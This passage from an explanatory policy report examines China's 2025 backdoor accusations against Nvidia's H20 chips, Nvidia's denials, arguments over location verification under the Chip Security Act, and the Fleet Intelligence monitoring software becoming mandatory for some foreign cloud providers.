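Not all state-run outlets followed this line. A CGTN (2025) commentary published on 15 August again described the bill's requirements correctly, and even accepted that the bill had its roots in "legitimate national security concerns". It objected that hackers might exploit the tracking mechanism, as American critics of the bill had also argued. ThePrint, an Indian news site that followed the Chinese online debate, listed suspicions of GPS tracking and unauthorised access to data alongside remote shutdown. The CAC had mentioned neither GPS nor data theft.

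### What happened to H20 sales

China has not publicly backed the claim with technical evidence. The CAC identified no flaw, test result or piece of firmware in its statement, and no known public finding shows that the H20 contains a backdoor. Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons. The CAC may have had evidence it didn't publish, since security agencies often keep such findings secret. But demonstrating a backdoor on an H20 would have been powerful propaganda, and Chinese engineers had plenty of the chips to examine.

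Beijing nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of firms over several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance fell short of a complete ban and was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer TSMC because of strong Chinese demand, DW noted.

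Five months later, China's position had shifted. By late January 2026, it had let three of its largest technology companies buy the stronger H200, according to a Washington Examiner photo caption citing Reuters.

### Why Beijing may have acted

China had real reasons to worry about security, even if the H20 had no backdoor. The White House had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, eight days before the summons. Under the plan, the Commerce Department and two White House offices would work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips, to make sure the chips were not in "countries of concern". The plan did not mention disabling them. *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, a Reuters Breakingviews column republished by The Daily Star, says this passage prompted the summons. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip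 over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions the plan and Foster's bill as context.

Events after the summons made the worry look more plausible. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that on 5 August a senior US official confirmed discussions about "software or physical changes" to chips that would make them easier to locate. A week later, DW's *消息人士：美国在AI芯片货物中暗装定位追踪器* (2025) reported that US authorities had secretly hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. This shows that US authorities were willing to track AI hardware without telling the buyer, but the trackers were not part of Nvidia's chips, so they are not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

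China's Ministry of State Security had also warned about foreign backdoors on 21 July, two days before the Action Plan came out, so the plan can't have prompted that warning. The ministry wrote that manufacturers of some foreign chips and devices might be able to control them remotely, for example by switching on a microphone. Geopolitechs says the ministry also suggested domestic chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts, which points to a second motive.

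Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and the H20 threatened that goal. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on the decision to allow the sales, argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology conflicts with Beijing's push for self-reliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken openly about this hope. They described the H20 as far from the best American chip and said that selling it could slow the growth of Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks. Yuyuan Tantian's complaints about the H20's age and energy use also make more sense as an argument for buying something else than as a warning about backdoors.

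The evidence for trade bargaining is thinner because it rests mostly on timing. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration had cleared H20 sales and, as Chen points out, only days after US and Chinese negotiators had met in Stockholm. China's Commerce Ministry had denied that Washington lifted the ban at China's request. If Beijing didn't want to owe Washington anything for the H20, it helped to treat the chip as a security problem rather than a favour. The Micron review had also led to direct talks between Beijing and senior American politicians. But at the time, Geopolitechs saw the trade talks as part of a thaw in relations that gave Nvidia a decent chance of satisfying the CAC.

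These motives are compatible, and the first two together probably explain the most. Security concerns explain the stricter guidance on government work. They don't explain as well why Beijing later let big companies buy the H200 from the same manufacturer, unless officials thought private firms could tolerate the risk. Reuters reported that Beijing was balancing its need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own when it made the H200 decision. The H20 was easier to give up because it was weaker and Chinese products came closer to replacing it.

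Whatever Beijing intended, the summons gave Chinese customers an official reason to distrust any chip that could report its location. Every new American proposal to track chips could now cost Nvidia sales in China.

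## What did Nvidia deny, and does its own tracking software contradict it?

In 2025 Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It did not deny that it could find out where a chip is, and four months after the CAC's summons it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that can do roughly that. Fleet Intelligence does not contradict the denial, because the chip's operator installs it and it has no function for turning a chip off. But Nvidia had also argued that such software is acceptable because customers choose it, and it now plans to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence.

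### The denial

On 31 July 2025, the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press (in a report carried by CTV News) that the company's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The CAC had raised both tracking and remote shutdown, but the statement did not address tracking.

Nvidia published a longer answer in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was answering both Beijing, which suspected that the chips already had such features, and some "pundits and policymakers" in Washington who, he said, wanted to require them. He probably had Foster's boot lock in mind, and perhaps the functionality study in the May bill, but he named neither Foster nor the Chip Security Act.

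Reber's main argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Nvidia's chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Engineers normally protect such systems with several layers of security, so an intruder who gets through one still faces the others. A kill switch lets its holder, or anyone who steals the holder's credentials, bypass them all. If the switch is part of the hardware, no software update can remove it. Reber compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

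This is a good argument against a permanent switch with one master key. It is weaker against Foster's split licensing key, since a thief would have to steal several shares. But even with that design, a working chip would need someone else's permission to run, which Reber also objected to.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed and the government introduced in 1993. The chip was meant to give callers strong encryption while letting the police listen in with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police who had tapped the line could get the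 two halves from the agencies, combine them and decrypt the call.

The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the access field passed a validity test. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that this test relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random access fields until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then use Clipper's encryption without giving the police a usable key.

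Blaze had found a way for users to escape the control, not a way for outsiders to listen to calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also uses the example against the Chip Security Act, gets this backwards when it says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. The stored keys were a real security worry, but exploiting the flaw Blaze found was more like a smuggler faking a location check than a hacker shutting down a hospital's chips.

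Clipper failed commercially too. The Center says only one commercial phone ever included it, and political support disappeared.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks by ping differ from Clipper in three ways: they need no new hardware, they cannot read the chip's data, and companies would run them rather than a secret government programme. The second difference matters most, because Clipper existed to expose the content of calls, whereas a ping exposes only a rough location. The Clipper comparison is a much stronger argument against a mandatory kill switch, which is what Reber used it for.

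### Reber's phone comparison

Some advocates of chip controls point out that people happily carry phones with "find my phone" and "remote wipe" features. Reber answered that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A government or manufacturer would control a kill switch, rather than the chip's owner.

He treated both phone features as models for a kill switch, although only remote wipe disables anything. Finding a phone is much closer to location verification, which he never discussed. He endorsed "open, transparent software" for monitoring and diagnostics, as long as customers know about it and consent. So his post is compatible with location-checking software that customers choose to use.

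The CAIS Action Fund quotes his sentence in support of the bill, but starts the quotation after the word "optional". The omission matters because a check the law requires is not optional, even if it runs in software and the owner can see everything it does.

### Can outsiders verify the denial?

Customers can only partly check Nvidia's denial for themselves. An H20 reaches the internet through the server that holds it, so the server's owner can record the traffic and look for unexplained messages. The owner can also disconnect the server, which would block any remote command. If Nvidia were sending the chips regular instructions, a careful customer would have a fair chance of noticing.

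A dormant switch would be much harder to rule out. It might respond only to a secret code too long to guess, or to a date, with no message to intercept. The H20 belongs to the same family as the H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, so inspecting the circuits one by one is not practical. Outsiders also cannot read all of the source code for Nvidia's firmware.

Nvidia's integrity checks do not settle the question either. Nvidia explained in May 2026 that they compare a chip's firmware with reference values it supplies. A pass means that nobody has altered the firmware Nvidia shipped, which does not help a customer who suspects Nvidia itself. Reber wrote that product security requires "independent validation", but he did not cite an outside audit of the H20.

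The lack of any public finding of a backdoor makes the denial more believable, but cannot prove it.

### Do location checks create weaknesses of their own?

The bill can be criticized on security grounds even if it requires no kill switch. In 2025, O'Grady argued for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that location checks would make chips less secure. The same chips go to American and allied governments, armed forces and hospitals, he wrote, so an attacker who broke the location mechanism might learn where sensitive computers are. Old chips might also keep their vulnerabilities for years. He also feared that an attacker could disable chips, but that argument relied on the functionality study, which later versions of the bill dropped.

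The CAIS Action Fund answers that pings would reuse the secure channels already used to verify the identity of Nvidia's chips, and would run separately from the customer's computing. They would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and the company would keep that location to itself unless it found credible evidence of diversion. Operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use, which can suggest when a company is training a model.

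These are good answers about the ping itself, but the Fund promises only "no new hardware vulnerabilities", and software can have flaws too. For example, the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show that version 1.2 closed off outside access to the monitoring program in one type of installation and repaired several checks on encrypted web connections. These repairs were routine, and the notes do not mention an attack, but they fixed the kind of flaw O'Grady was worried about. A central record of who owns each chip and where it should be, which CSET considers necessary for enforcement, would also be a more attractive target than any single ping.

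O'Grady's worry about performance looks weaker. He expected location mechanisms to need extra components, power and processing. But Nvidia (2026) said in April that its Fleet Intelligence program uses under 1% of the server's main processor, and that program does far more than answer pings.

His stronger point was that a correct location can still mislead. Location verification cannot show whether a chip in Singapore is serving Google or a Chinese shell company that is training a model. The Commerce Department separately addressed part of this problem in November 2026 with rules on remote access to chips in third countries.

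### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade group, whose members include Nvidia, has focused on whether the checks would work. In July 2025 it joined TechNet, a technology lobby group, and others in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. According to Transformer, they wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

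The CAIS Action Fund had already replied to an earlier trade-association letter, which demanded that the technology first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The Fund called this demand a Catch-22, arguing that the industry opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. It also pointed to working prototypes on H100 chips and quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

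Foster says Nvidia went further in private. According to Bot Mutiny, he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he is a sponsor of the bill and says the company never put anything in writing, but it fits what Nvidia had built by then.

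"Potentially infeasible" is now hard to defend for the basic technology, and the bill also allows audits, which need no new technology. "Untested" is easier to defend. A company that volunteers to monitor its own chips has no reason to fake their location, so even a large voluntary deployment provides little evidence of how the checks would hold up against smugglers.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

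Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported on 9 December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The company had been demonstrating it privately for some months. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the software relies on the delay in signals between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

Nvidia then announced the product as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centres healthy, without mentioning smuggling. It also extended its earlier denial by saying that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology", a phrase that does not rule out tracking by software.

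The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Nvidia's documentation describes the process:

1. The data centre's operator downloads a small program, the agent, and installs it on each server.
2. The operator enrols the server with a token from Nvidia. At this point the operator can also give it a "compute zone", a label for the place where it is.
3. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. They cover temperature, power, memory, errors, how busy the chips are, and details of the server's processor, disks, network and software.
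4. On newer chips, the agent also collects measurements of the firmware, which the chip signs with its own key. Nvidia's servers check them daily or on demand.

Step 4 did not work on the H20 when the service launched in May, because Nvidia offered these signed checks only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and the H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation. The agent could monitor a Hopper chip but could not prove the chip's identity this way.

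Nvidia says the agent is read-only and cannot disable a chip, and it has published the source code so that customers can check. The commands in Nvidia's *Usage* guide start and stop monitoring, report on the machine, and enrol the machine in the service or remove it. None of them stops or slows a chip. If an operator stops the agent, the monitoring ends but the chip keeps computing.

That freedom makes the software safe for owners but rather weak against smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the opt-in design as a drawback, because someone who has smuggled chips into China has no reason to install the software. A smuggler whose servers were already enrolled could remove them from the service. The removed machines would still appear in inventory reports, but the reports would not show where the chips had gone.

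The strength of the location evidence is also unclear. The service has location fields for each machine and each compute zone, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* does not explain how Nvidia verifies a location. Since version 1.4.2, the zone label has come from the agent, where the operator sets it, so a dishonest operator could presumably label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore". Customers can download digitally signed inventory reports, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* documentation, but a signature only shows that nobody changed the report afterwards. Export control would have to rely on the signal delays, and Nvidia, rather than the independent body CSET recommended, runs the servers that measure them.

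### From an option to a requirement

For most of the year after the launch, Nvidia avoided presenting Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could serve that purpose. Bot Mutiny reported that Nvidia did not answer directly but called known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

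The company changed course within weeks. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. These providers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

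The requirement comes from Nvidia rather than Congress, and it applies to one group of customers. Nvidia has not announced a start date or said what will happen to a provider that removes the agent. Nvidia might, for example, refuse further sales or support, which would put pressure on the provider without interfering with the chips it already has.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. He added that his company would still promise to use Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped get approval for chips. This gives some support to the CAIS Action Fund's argument that verification could help American exports, rather than to O'Grady's fear that it would drive buyers to Chinese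 suppliers. But buyers who can choose a Chinese chip may well react differently from those who need an American licence.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His opening statement covered smuggling, intermediaries and remote access to chips, but did not mention location tracking or remote shutdown.

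### Which parts of the denial still hold?

Fleet Intelligence does not contradict Nvidia's denial of kill switches, because none of its documented functions can disable a chip. It does not contradict the denial of backdoors either, because Nvidia has documented the software and the operator installs it. The July statement was about remote access through something "in our chips", whereas Fleet Intelligence is an agent on the server that the operator can delete. The December claim about "hardware tracking technology" is narrower than it sounds, because the software does rely on security features inside the chip, although those features do not report a location by themselves.

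Whether the software counts as spyware depends partly on whose data it collects. A cloud provider installs the agent knowingly, but its customers may not know that Nvidia receives readings on how heavily they use their rented chips unless the provider tells them.

Reber's appeal to "the user's knowledge and consent" has weakened the most. A foreign cloud provider will still know about the software, but it will have to accept it to do business with Nvidia. This is closer to a car dealer who will only sell the car with a tracker fitted, which is still far from the dealer with a remote control for the brake.

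The CAC's remark that Nvidia's tracking technology was mature also looks more credible than it did in July 2025. Nvidia was ready to demonstrate a version within months, and it had never denied being able to build one. No comparable evidence has appeared for what the CAC said about remote shutdown.
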